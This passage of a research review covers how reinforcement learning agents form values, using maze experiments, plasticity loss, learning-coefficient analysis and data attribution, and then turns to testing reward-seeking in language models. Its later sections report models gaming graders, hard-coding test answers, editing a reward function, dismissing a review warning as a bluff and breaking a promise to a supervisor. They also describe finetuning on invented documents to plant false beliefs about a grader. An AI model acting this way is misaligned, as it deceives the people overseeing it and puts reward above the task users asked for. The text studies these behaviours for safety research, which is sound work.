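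The evidence is also limited because Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that many similar training histories can largely substitute for repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but not for individual cases like the blue-diamond agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents sometimes acquired opposite preferences when only the seed differed. By a standard rule of thumb, an experimenter needs about 16 agents per order for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the two orders' average scores, if that difference equals the standard deviation of scores across seeds.

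All the agents were also convolutional networks trained with PPO. The dominance of shape over colour reflects how these networks process images, so another architecture might have learned different values from the same schedule. Some shard theorists expect architecture to matter little, so trying a second one is an obvious extension. Brown and Young suggest trying value-based algorithms such as DQN. Such algorithms store old experience and keep learning from it, which mixes early and late rewards and might weaken any effect of order.

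The coherence of the scores counts against the idea that an agent's liking for an object depends on the alternative on offer. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, for example, would not fit a single scale. The scores don't count against values that switch on and off with the surroundings, because these mazes weren't used to test that.

Combining the crossover with a change of context would give a sharper test. Suppose the first stage, on red crosses, uses blue floors and the second, on black crosses, uses orange floors. If the liking for crosses is active only on blue floors, it can't lead the agent to the black crosses, so it can't stop the agent from learning to value black. In the worked example, black would end at 1 instead of 0.5. An agent with one goal for all contexts should show the same inhibition on either floor. The first stage would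 need some unrewarded crosses on orange floors, since an agent that has only seen blue floors has no reason to treat orange ones differently. The plain-heuristics account also fits the outcome shard theory predicts, so the test mainly separates shard theory from the unified-goal account.

### Persistent values and lost plasticity

Early training could also have lasting effects for a reason unrelated to values. Neural networks often become worse at learning as training continues, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines it as being unable to improve as effectively as a newly initialized network. A network in this state might keep its old preferences and acquire only weak new ones just because its weights no longer change usefully. Brown and Young note that their results are consistent with such effects, but they did not design their experiment to separate the two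 explanations.

One form of the problem is primacy bias, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes as a tendency to rely on early experience and ignore useful evidence that comes later. The paper attributes this to training on a growing store of experience, so the agent trains on its earliest experience most often. In one of the paper's experiments, recounted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), 100 steps of excessive updates at the start harmed an agent's performance for hundreds of thousands of steps. PPO discards its experience after each round of updates, so this particular cause can't explain Brown and Young's results.

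Dormant neurons may also reduce a network's ability to learn. A neuron counts as dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, falls below a small threshold. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that such neurons accumulate during training and linked them to a failure to adapt to new tasks. But *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they may be a symptom rather than a cause, so counting them would not settle whether a network can still learn.

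Networks trained with PPO can still lose plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small grid worlds, with a new set of 100 grids in each round. Agents that kept their weights between rounds learned less well than agents that started afresh each time, even though all the grids came from the same distribution. Large weights and dead units, which no longer respond to any input, accompanied the decline. Brown and Young's agents may have lost less plasticity because they saw a new maze in every episode instead of the same 100 repeatedly.

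Two of Brown and Young's observations count against lost plasticity as the main explanation. Their agents often did worse when the goal changed but then recovered quickly. More tellingly, the agents had the most trouble with the new feature of a second goal when the two goals had something in common. A network that had become worse at learning in general should have had trouble with any new goal. The projection model also produces both persistence and inhibition in an agent whose ability to learn never declines.

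An experimenter could separate the explanations more directly by restoring a network's plasticity between the two stages without changing what the agent does. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, developed a method for this. It freezes the last layers of the network, $h_\theta$, and adds two identical copies of new, randomly initialized layers:

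$$h_{\theta}(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

The copies cancel out at first, so the agent behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only $\theta'_1$ in these layers, while $\theta$ and $\theta'_2$ stay frozen. In the Atari game Phoenix, an agent that had stopped improving doubled its final score after such an injection. In Assault, another stalled agent gained nothing, since it had stalled because it had not discovered a useful action.

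In the crossover, the experimenter would copy each agent after the first stage, inject new layers into one copy and train both on the second goal. The measurement is how much they come to value the second goal's new feature:

| Condition | If the old value blocks the new one | If the network has lost plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Goals share a feature | Low | Low |
| Goals share no feature | High | Low |
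| Goals share a feature, new layers injected | Low | High |

Blocking should persist despite the injection because the agent still walks to crosses from the first step of the second stage, so it has little to learn about black.

The control is useless if the injection doesn't restore learning, and with PPO it may not. Juliani and Ash found that agents with injected layers did worse than agents left alone, and *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports little effect from injections at three different points in training. The experimenter should therefore first show that the injection helps an agent that has clearly lost plasticity, for example after many rounds of Juliani and Ash's task.

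Juliani and Ash had more success with methods that shrink the weights or pull them back towards where they started. But what the agent learned to value in the first stage is stored in the same weights, so these methods may erase it. If inhibition then disappeared, the experimenter would not know whether the network had regained its plasticity or just lost its old goal. The experimenter could address this by using the method from the start of training in every group, then checking before the second stage that the agents value their first goal as much as agents trained without the method do.

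The length of the first stage also matters. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents that reuse stored experience lose the most plasticity very early in training. An experiment could switch goals after 100,000 steps in some agents and after 3 million in others. This would show whether inhibition grows with the strength of the first value or is already present after the early loss of plasticity.

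Testing whether the old value persists needs a separate control, because an injection freezes the layers that may contain it. In Brown and Young's main analysis, the first goal was absent from the second stage, so an agent lost no reward by continuing to value it. The experimenter could instead leave the old goal in the second-stage mazes as a distractor, so that every detour to it reduces the agent's reward. If an agent from the worked example has learned to value red crosses at 2 and is then trained on black rings with red crosses still present, the first update in Brown and Young's model takes 0.79 points each from red and cross for every 0.89 it adds to each of black and ring.

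If real agents drop their old goal that quickly, values persisted in the original experiment only because nothing opposed them. If they learn to reach black rings at the normal speed but keep detouring to red crosses for a long time, the old value is entrenched. A loss of plasticity could not easily explain that result, since the same network would have just learned a new goal without difficulty.

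## Tracking how values form inside the network

Suppose an agent heads for the top left corner early in training, but by the end walks to the cheese wherever it is. The network may have kept its corner-seeking computation and added a stronger one for cheese, or training may have replaced the old computation. A broader goal may also have absorbed it, so that the parts of the network that once took the agent to the corner now move it up and left whenever the cheese is in that direction. A choice test on the finished agent can easily miss the difference, especially if the agent now earns full reward.

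Checkpoints let the experimenter give the agent the same tests at every stage and follow the same parts of the network between stages. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed a research programme for this kind of study. It builds on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

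### Complexity and the switch between solutions

The theory's central measurement is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which captures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings around a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define the LLC as

$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}$$

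The local learning coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the solution's. In reinforcement learning, regret replaces loss.

In a network with a single weight $w$ and a regret of $w^2$, regret stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ shrinks this range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or half a bit, so the LLC is 1/2. If the regret is $w^4$ instead, it is flatter around its minimum, and the LLC is only 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect regret adds nothing to the LLC. A solution with an LLC of 28 is therefore about as constrained as one with 56 independent weights that each affect regret quadratically.

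The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that do well on the trajectories (records of episodes) seen so far. After $n$ trajectories, weights with regret $G$ count in proportion to $e^{-nG}$. Around any one solution, only weights whose extra regret is below about $1/n$ still count for much, and their volume shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\lambda}$. Multiplying the two factors gives $e^{-nG}n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

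$$F_n \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

The solution with the lowest free energy has most of the probability. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that a free energy formula already known for supervised learning also holds for reinforcement learning under certain conditions.

Regret counts in proportion to $n$ and complexity only in proportion to its logarithm, so a simple solution with some regret can win at first and lose later. Let the simple solution have regret $G_1$ and LLC $\lambda_1$, and let the complex one have a lower regret $G_2$ and a higher LLC $\lambda_2$. Their free energies are equal when

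$$nG_1 + \lambda_1 \log n = nG_2 + \lambda_2 \log n$$

Moving the regrets to one side and the LLCs to the other gives the switching point $n^*$:

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{G_1 - G_2}$$

Suppose going to the corner is simpler than going to the cheese by 10 units of LLC but has 0.05 more regret. The right-hand side is 10/0.05 = 200, and $n^*$ is about 1,460. The switch is abrupt, with the learner's odds going from about 11 to 1 for the corner policy after 1,400 trajectories to about 500 to 1 for the cheese policy after 1,600.

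Halving the share of mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner reduces the difference in regret to 0.025 and raises the switching point to about 3,230. If the cheese is always in the corner, both policies have zero regret and the learner favours the simpler one however long training lasts. This explains goal misgeneralization without using the concept of values.

### Cheese in the corner of an open grid

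Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of the 2025 cheese-in-the-corner task. The grid is 13 by 13 squares, including a wall around the edge, which leaves an open area of 11 by 11 squares for the agent and the cheese. The agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount rate $\gamma$ for every move after the first. With $\gamma = 0.98$, reaching the cheese in ten moves earns 0.83.

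A mixing parameter $\alpha$ sets how often the proxy, going to the top left corner, differs from the goal, reaching the cheese. The cheese is on a random square with probability $\alpha$ and in the corner otherwise. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent learns to go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. At $\alpha = 1$ it has no reason to favour the corner and skips the stages in which it would head there.

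In between, training goes through long plateaus separated by fairly rapid changes. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents at each of 12 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. They studied the LLC most closely in 25 agents with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, because these settings most often produced all three phases below.

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
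| Drift | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 |
| Corner | Takes a shortest route to the top left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 |

Regret dropped sharply at each phase change while the LLC rose sharply, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In the corner phase, the agent can collect randomly placed cheese only if the cheese is neither below the agent nor to its right. This holds for 29 percent of the possible positions, so the agent still has plenty of reward to gain. In the run they illustrate, stopping training after 2,000 updates would have left an agent that goes to the corner.

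The phases also depended on the settings. With a higher discount rate, wasted moves reduce the return less, and agents with higher rates stayed in the drift phase longer. When $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\alpha$ was 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped the corner phase and went straight from drift to cheese. A few agents passed through another phase, in which they would go up, down or left to the cheese but never right (or the equivalent with the axes swapped).

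To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, the researchers repeatedly nudged the weights with random noise while pulling them back towards the checkpoint, then multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. An estimate of 126 means that the nudged agents had, on average, 0.126 more regret than the original. One clear weakness of this method is that random changes can harm a good policy more than a bad one, so the LLC might simply depend on the policy's regret. The researchers tested for a linear relation between the two in 23 runs and rejected it, but that test doesn't rule out a curved relation.

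Their stronger evidence comes from LLC estimates made only on levels with the cheese in the corner. The corner and cheese policies both have zero regret on these levels, so neither reward nor success can distinguish them. The LLC estimate still often jumped or changed slope when the agent began seeking cheese elsewhere, so it seems to reflect an internal change that behaviour on these levels doesn't reveal. Because these estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, a single jump is weak evidence.

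The LLC also fell slowly in the second half of the cheese phase, when the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think it fell because training found simpler ways to represent the same policy. The overall size of the weights kept growing throughout, so shrinking weights can't be the cause. The network may have been discarding what was left of its corner-seeking computation, or it may have been simplifying how it finds cheese. The difference would matter a great deal to shard theorists, but the LLC can't distinguish between the two.

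### How far the theory reaches

The formula describes a Bayesian learner, while the agents learned by gradient descent, and how closely the two correspond is an open problem. The numbers from the grid show how large the gap can be. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, the corner policy misses the cheese in about 42 percent of training levels, so its regret is about 0.37 higher than the cheese policy's. Given an LLC difference of about 203, the formula puts the switching point at roughly 4,600 trajectories. But the illustrated run was still in the corner phase after 2,000 updates, each using 9,600 copies of the environment, so it had learned from at least 19 million trajectories by then. The formula predicted the order of the phases correctly, but it can't be used to forecast when they happen.

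The proofs also require smooth activation functions, but the agents used ReLU, which has a kink at zero. They assume that a move always has the same result, and extending them to most environments with chance events will need new techniques. The random-noise method may also give a biased estimate, and nobody has yet worked out how large the bias would be.

Wang and Murfet found some evidence that gradient descent responds to the LLC roughly as the theory predicts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One requires the brackets to nest properly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it accepts strings such as ")(". Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the LLC of each solution, then changed the mix of examples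 to make the unwanted rule more complex. Retraining on the new mix changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

This supports shard theory's ambitious claim that designers can choose how an agent generalizes by choosing its training. However, the calculation doesn't involve shards, and the task was supervised learning with no rewards.

### Which rewards act at which time

The LLC shows when a network changes, and data attribution can help show which training examples changed it. The influence of one example on another is the change in loss on the second if training gives the first slightly more weight. Standard methods compute one influence score at the end of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead computed it at many checkpoints. They sampled weights near each checkpoint and measured whether the losses on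 the two examples rose and fell together:

$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

A negative number means that more weight on example $i$ reduces the loss on example $j$.

In a toy experiment, a small network learned the features of eight objects arranged in a hierarchy. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. Training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was learning what animals have in common, but interfered with that learning once it had to tell mammals from birds.

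To check that these scores reflected real effects, Lee and colleagues removed the dog from training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different times. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most, because by then the network was learning to tell the two apart.

The theory also predicts that influence can peak when a network changes phase. Suppose the sampled weights follow the corner policy with probability $p$ and the cheese policy otherwise. The difference between the two policies adds

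$$p(1-p)\,(\ell_i^{\text{corner}} - \ell_i^{\text{cheese}})(\ell_j^{\text{corner}} - \ell_j^{\text{cheese}})$$

to the covariance. Let $i$ and $j$ be two levels with cheese at the bottom right, each with a regret of 0.9 under the corner policy and zero under the cheese policy. The extra term is 0.04 when $p$ is 0.95 and reaches 0.20 when $p$ is 0.5. For a level with cheese in the corner, both policies have zero regret and the term is zero. A peak therefore picks out the examples on which the old and new policies disagree.

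Lee and colleagues also changed the training of a small language model while it was learning induction, or predicting that a word will be followed by the same word as earlier in the text. For 500 steps, they multiplied the weight of the relevant words by four. They did this at a different time in each run, keeping the initial parameters and data order the same. Without extra weight, the attention heads responsible for induction formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Extra weight near the start delayed them or prevented them from forming properly.

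This is evidence for path dependence. An idealized Bayesian learner ends up with the same probabilities whatever order the data comes in, so moving the extra weight would not change what it had learned by the end. The experiment seems to have included only one run per window, though, so different initial parameters could give a different pattern.

To apply this to values, an experimenter could replace the loss on the second example with a measure of preference, such as how much more likely the agent is to move towards the cheese than towards the corner in a fixed set of test levels. The training examples would be episodes, grouped by where the cheese was. The experimenter would compute each group's influence at every checkpoint and then check the results by withholding rewards. Withholding rewards is easy in Elliott and colleagues' set-up because their update multiplies each change by the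 reward that followed it, so an episode without a reward contributes nothing to the update.

The most useful comparison is between a reward's effects on cheese-seeking in different places. If values are contextual, a reward for cheese on the right should mainly strengthen the pursuit of cheese on the right, whereas if the agent is learning a single goal of reaching cheese, a reward anywhere should strengthen the pursuit of cheese everywhere. The agents that would go in every direction except right suggest that learning is at least sometimes local. But plain heuristics would be local too, and a convolutional network spreads learning across the grid whatever the agent values. The experimenter should therefore compare a reward's influence on cheese-seeking in different directions with its influence on an unrelated task in the same network.

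In reinforcement learning, unlike in the bracket and language experiments, withholding a reward changes the later training data, because the changed agent visits different squares and earns different rewards. The influence score at a checkpoint leaves out these later effects, but an experiment that deletes rewards and continues training includes them. If the two disagree, the reward may have affected the agent's values mainly by changing its later experience.

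### Why staged learning fits several accounts

All four accounts can explain why the agent first drifts, then goes to the corner, and later goes to the cheese. A shard theorist can say that a corner shard forms first and a cheese shard later joins it. A unified-goal theorist can say that one goal is replaced by another that earns more reward. On the plain-heuristics account, the network's rules become more detailed, and on the reward-pursuit account, the agent gets better at finding reward.

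The corner phase is the most interesting for shard theory, because both proxies affect behaviour at once. The agent goes to the corner but passes through the cheese when it can do so without a detour. This doesn't show that it values both, since it gives up nothing for the cheese. In the training levels the episode ends at the cheese, so researchers can't observe the agent's route beyond it. They could run the detour test on these checkpoints by placing the cheese slightly off the agent's route.

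Elliott and colleagues argue that a phase change in training can bring in a fundamentally different algorithm, whereas on what they call the standard view, later policies refine and add to earlier ones. Shard theory's claim of lasting path dependence fits better with the standard view, because a computation that has been replaced can't continue to affect the agent's behavior. A total replacement at every transition would count against that claim, even if each policy along the way was contextual. But a rise in the LLC is compatible with both views, since adding a second computation to the first also makes a network more complex.

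In *ricraz's shortform*, the forum writer ricraz takes the plain-heuristics view of shard theory, but thinks it would be more useful to study how heuristics combine into a hierarchy of subagents, with higher levels increasingly directed at goals. On that view, the corner-seeking computation might survive as a component of cheese-seeking rather than as a separate value. To distinguish between these possibilities, the experimenter has to find out what the old computation now does.

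### Probes and removals

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. An experimenter could train one probe for the direction of the cheese and another for the direction of the corner, then track both across checkpoints. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that researchers haven't often used such methods on agents of this type.

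In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for particular concepts inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found the first mechanistic evidence that an agent without a separate model of its environment can learn to plan. Probes for planned routes may therefore also be worth trying, since they could help distinguish an agent that plans a route to the corner from one that just tends to move up and left.

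The picture already shows where the agent and the cheese are, so a probe may be able to read the directions even from an untrained network. The experimenter should measure how much better the probe does after the network is trained. Agents trained at $\alpha = 1$ never had a reason to favour the corner, so they show how much of the corner signal comes just from finding cheese everywhere.

A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the agent uses it. To test that, experimenters have to remove the candidate circuit. They would first find the smallest set of channels in a corner-phase checkpoint whose removal stops the agent from going to the corner, much as the earlier edits to the maze-solving network made it ignore cheese. They would then remove the same channels from later checkpoints and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random channels.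 An empty grid adds a simple behavioural test, because an agent that still values the corner may go there when there is no cheese to pursue.

| What happened to the corner-seeking computation | Corner signal in later checkpoints | Effect of removing the old channels later |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as a separate value | Remains | The agent still finds cheese but stops going to the corner of an empty grid |
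| Replaced | Fades to the level of the $\alpha = 1$ agents | Little or none |
| Absorbed into cheese-seeking | May remain | The agent has trouble reaching cheese above it or to its left |

Channels can change their function during training, so the experimenter should search again at each later checkpoint. Otherwise a corner-seeking computation that had moved to other channels would seem to have disappeared. Repeating the removal at the start and end of the cheese phase would also help explain the slow fall in the LLC. If the old channels mattered at the start but not at the end, the network was probably discarding an old computation.

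If a separate value survives, that would favour shard theory over the unified-goal account, particularly if the value could still lead the agent to take detours. It would do little to distinguish shard theory from plain heuristics unless the agent pursued the corner competently. Shard theory's claim about order would be weakened most if the value were replaced.

### Branching runs on either side of a transition

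An experimenter can test whether the same reward has different effects before and after a transition by copying the agent at a checkpoint on each side and giving both copies the same treatment. Observing a single run can't show this. Brown and Young also copied trained agents to study order effects, but they branched after a fixed number of steps, regardless of any change inside the network.

Elliott and colleagues' grid allows an unusually clean version of this experiment. The experimenter runs training to the end, finds when the agent switched from going to the corner to going to the cheese, and returns to checkpoints about 200 updates before and after the switch. From each checkpoint, one branch trains for 500 updates on levels with the cheese always in the corner, and another trains for 500 updates on the ordinary mix. All branches then continue on the ordinary mix until they reach the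 same total number of updates.

On the corner levels, agents from both checkpoints take a shortest route to the corner and earn nearly the same reward, so this experiment avoids the difficulty that crossover experiments have in equalizing reward. The agents differ mainly in what leads them there, so shard theory predicts that the block will strengthen the pull of the corner in the earlier copy and the pull of cheese in the later one.

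Researchers first have to compare the two branches from each checkpoint, to remove any difference that existed before the block. If the block leaves the earlier copy with a stronger liking for the corner, and that stronger liking survives the shared final training, the result supports lasting path dependence. If both copies end up the same, training has probably converged regardless of what the agent valued when the rewards arrived. On the reward-pursuit account, no difference should last, because the final mix makes the same policy best for every copy. On the unified-goal account, the block can delay a change of goal, but it can't leave a separate pull towards the corner in an agent that now pursues cheese. The plain-heuristics account is compatible with either result.

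The final agents may all earn full reward on ordinary levels, so the experimenter needs more sensitive tests. Besides using the empty grid and removing old channels, the experimenter could reward agents for going to the corner, give no reward for cheese placed elsewhere, and count how many updates each agent needs to learn the task. Faster relearning would suggest that some of the old computation had survived, even if it no longer affected behaviour.

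An agent that almost always makes the best move learns very little from further reward, so the block might have no effect on either copy. A pilot run should therefore check that the block measurably changes the weights or preferences. If it doesn't, the experimenter can lengthen the block or add a training bonus that keeps the agent's moves partly random.

Lengthening the block also tests shard theory against the preference for simple solutions. When the cheese is always in the corner, both policies have zero regret, so the free energy formula favours whichever has the lower LLC on those levels. If that is the corner policy, a Bayesian learner would eventually abandon cheese-seeking. Shard theory gives more reason to expect cheese-seeking to persist, because it still leads the agent to reward. The experimenter can periodically test the later copy on levels with the cheese elsewhere, freezing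 the weights during each test. If the agent keeps going to the cheese, the reason may be that gradient descent is too slow to find the simpler policy. A return to the corner would be more informative, since it would show that continued reward isn't enough to maintain a learned value.

The branches from one run share their starting weights and early experience, so the experimenter can compare them in pairs. With about ten independent runs, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference between branches as large as the standard deviation of that difference across runs. The experimenter should locate the transition separately in each run, because a fixed number of updates could fall before it in some agents and after it in others. Agents trained with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.98$ allow another comparison, because some skipped the corner phase and others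 went through it, although they differed only in random seed. If corner-seeking leaves a lasting trace, that trace should be stronger in the agents that went through the phase.

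## Testing whether an agent pursues reward itself

Pursuit of reward is easier to test for in language models than in maze agents. Language models learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, and researchers can change what the models believe about a particular grader.

### Reward optimizing, reward-seeking and specification gaming

People often use the term "reward hacking" for three kinds of behaviour that bear differently on shard theory.

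In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that scores well. For example, a model asked to write a function may instead write out the expected answer to each unit test (an automatic check of whether a program works). This does not require any knowledge of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

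A reward-seeking system acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

A reward optimizer, in Turner's sense, would rather get reward than finish its task. Turner's 2022 essay gives the example of a person who would rather get the reward of eating pizza without eating it than eat pizza and get no reward. A programming model of this kind would make its reward function always return the maximum score instead of writing the program.

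Shard theory denied only that reinforcement learning generally produces reward optimizers. Specification gaming fits shard theory well, since training strengthens whatever scored.

Researchers define reward-seeking differently. Turner defines a reward optimizer only by its choices, so an agent could be one without representing reward internally. Højmark and colleagues require a reward-seeker to represent its grader, but it may still complete every task if it believes the grader wants that. Their definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

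### What Turner still holds

When language models began to cheat often on their tasks, people asked Turner whether this had refuted the 2022 essay. He drafted a post conceding part of the point, then remembered that the essay had not been about specification gaming. In a later essay, he argues that almost all the cheating observed so far is specification gaming. Commenting on one set of results, he said that the AI optimizes for things like passing the tests.

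He maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's target, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that primarily optimize their reward signal. Only the last claim is a forecast. The other two are about how to understand reward, and he thinks they would hold even if someone trained a reward optimizer.

However, Turner has withdrawn one argument, that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. A language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it may well have such thoughts. Turner now accepts that training can reinforce "shards which seek out reward".

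He has two further reasons to think reward optimizers are more likely than he believed in 2022. Models are trained on text that says clever AIs always try to get reward, and they may come to act out that stereotype. Language models' priorities have also proved easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could probably create a reward optimizer just by telling a model to be one.

He still predicts that no system will spontaneously become a reward optimizer, but says a published result about a system trained by reinforcement learning would prove him wrong if it met three conditions. First, given a clear choice between completing the task and getting more reward without completing it, the system must choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across diverse tasks. Second, this behaviour must come from standard training, not from instructions to maximize reward or finetuning (further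 training) on demonstrations of doing so. Third, the system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

Turner's other forecast concerns whether reinforcement learning is responsible for the behaviour. He would lose it only if he lost the first forecast and at least one of three further conditions held. Researchers might replicate the result in a model trained without any text about AI, which would be expensive. They might show that the behaviour persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of misbehaving AI with a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable. Or a credible analysis might trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

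The forecasts are narrower than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer because they cover only models that influence the reward signal. A model that ignored its tasks and walked to any visible source of reward in its environment would make exactly the choices the definition describes, but Turner could fairly say that it had not tampered with anything.

Turner's evidence for his forecast is about tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic researchers tried to nudge their model Claude by stages towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, far below 70 percent, although the function was clearly broken. However, this low count doesn't show that Claude preferred doing the task, because a model may also leave its reward function alone if the idea of editing it rarely comes up. Turner also acknowledges that nobody has experimental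 data on reward optimization without tampering. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward, because "to get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well", an imitation of how AIs talk in stories, or a step towards some other goal.

### Reward hints in the prompt

The simplest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to tell it what the grader rewards. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes such tests on checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that trained only for capability. An instruction asked for one thing, while a field labelled as reward hinted that another would score. Late in training, the model followed the hint more often than it had earlier, and more often than the finished o3, which had received safety training.

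Late checkpoints also tended to follow hints about a "score" or a "grade", but not about a "cost" or a "loss", so they were not obeying just any extra text in the prompt. The last checkpoint worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned.

Testing with prompts is difficult because a capable model may suspect a test. When the researchers warned that humans would review the reasoning behind any violation, the late checkpoint often concluded that the warning was a bluff. Højmark and colleagues saw a model side with users against the grader described in the prompt because it thought the actual graders would reward this, so its apparent loyalty to users came from seeking reward.

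### Contrastive document finetuning

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore put the belief into the model by finetuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, all written as though a false claim were true. The model then tends to treat the claim as background knowledge rather than as information from a prompt.

In their simplest experiments, the claim is about a choice of programming style that doesn't affect whether the program works. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, totaling roughly 10 million tokens (word fragments), stating that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives comprehensions higher scores. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model being tested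 might just imitate the example.

Finetuning on these documents alone would give an ambiguous result. If the model starts to write comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers call this second possibility belief transfer, and it spoiled their early trials. One model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

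To prevent this, they add an opposing authority, such as OpenAI's leadership. Another 4,600 documents describe the leadership as wanting loops, and one copy of the model trains on these together with the documents in which the grader wants comprehensions. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents about each authority match in number, total length and general tone. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

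Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account from July, define the grader gap as

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers that show the feature $f$, such as comprehensions. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the opposing authority $D$ prefers the alternative. In the second term, their preferences are reversed. A model that obeys only $G$ has a gap of 100 points, and one that obeys only $D$ has a gap of −100. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both or that it gives them equal weight.

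### Results from the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at four checkpoints of the capability-focused o3 run, before any safety training. They used three style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They finetuned two copies of the model for each style and each of the six pairs of authorities, making 36 models per checkpoint.

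Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew in the grader's favour from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among the other three changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever it had read. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but the gap between the grader and users probably shrank on tasks that mix programming with an ethical dilemma.

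They then replaced style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In this test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to complete a programming task, and can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

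| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The researchers usually express gaps in log-odds, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. This means the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training.

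The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before the finetuning, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty caused a large change, even though the same model had learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A similar difference appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

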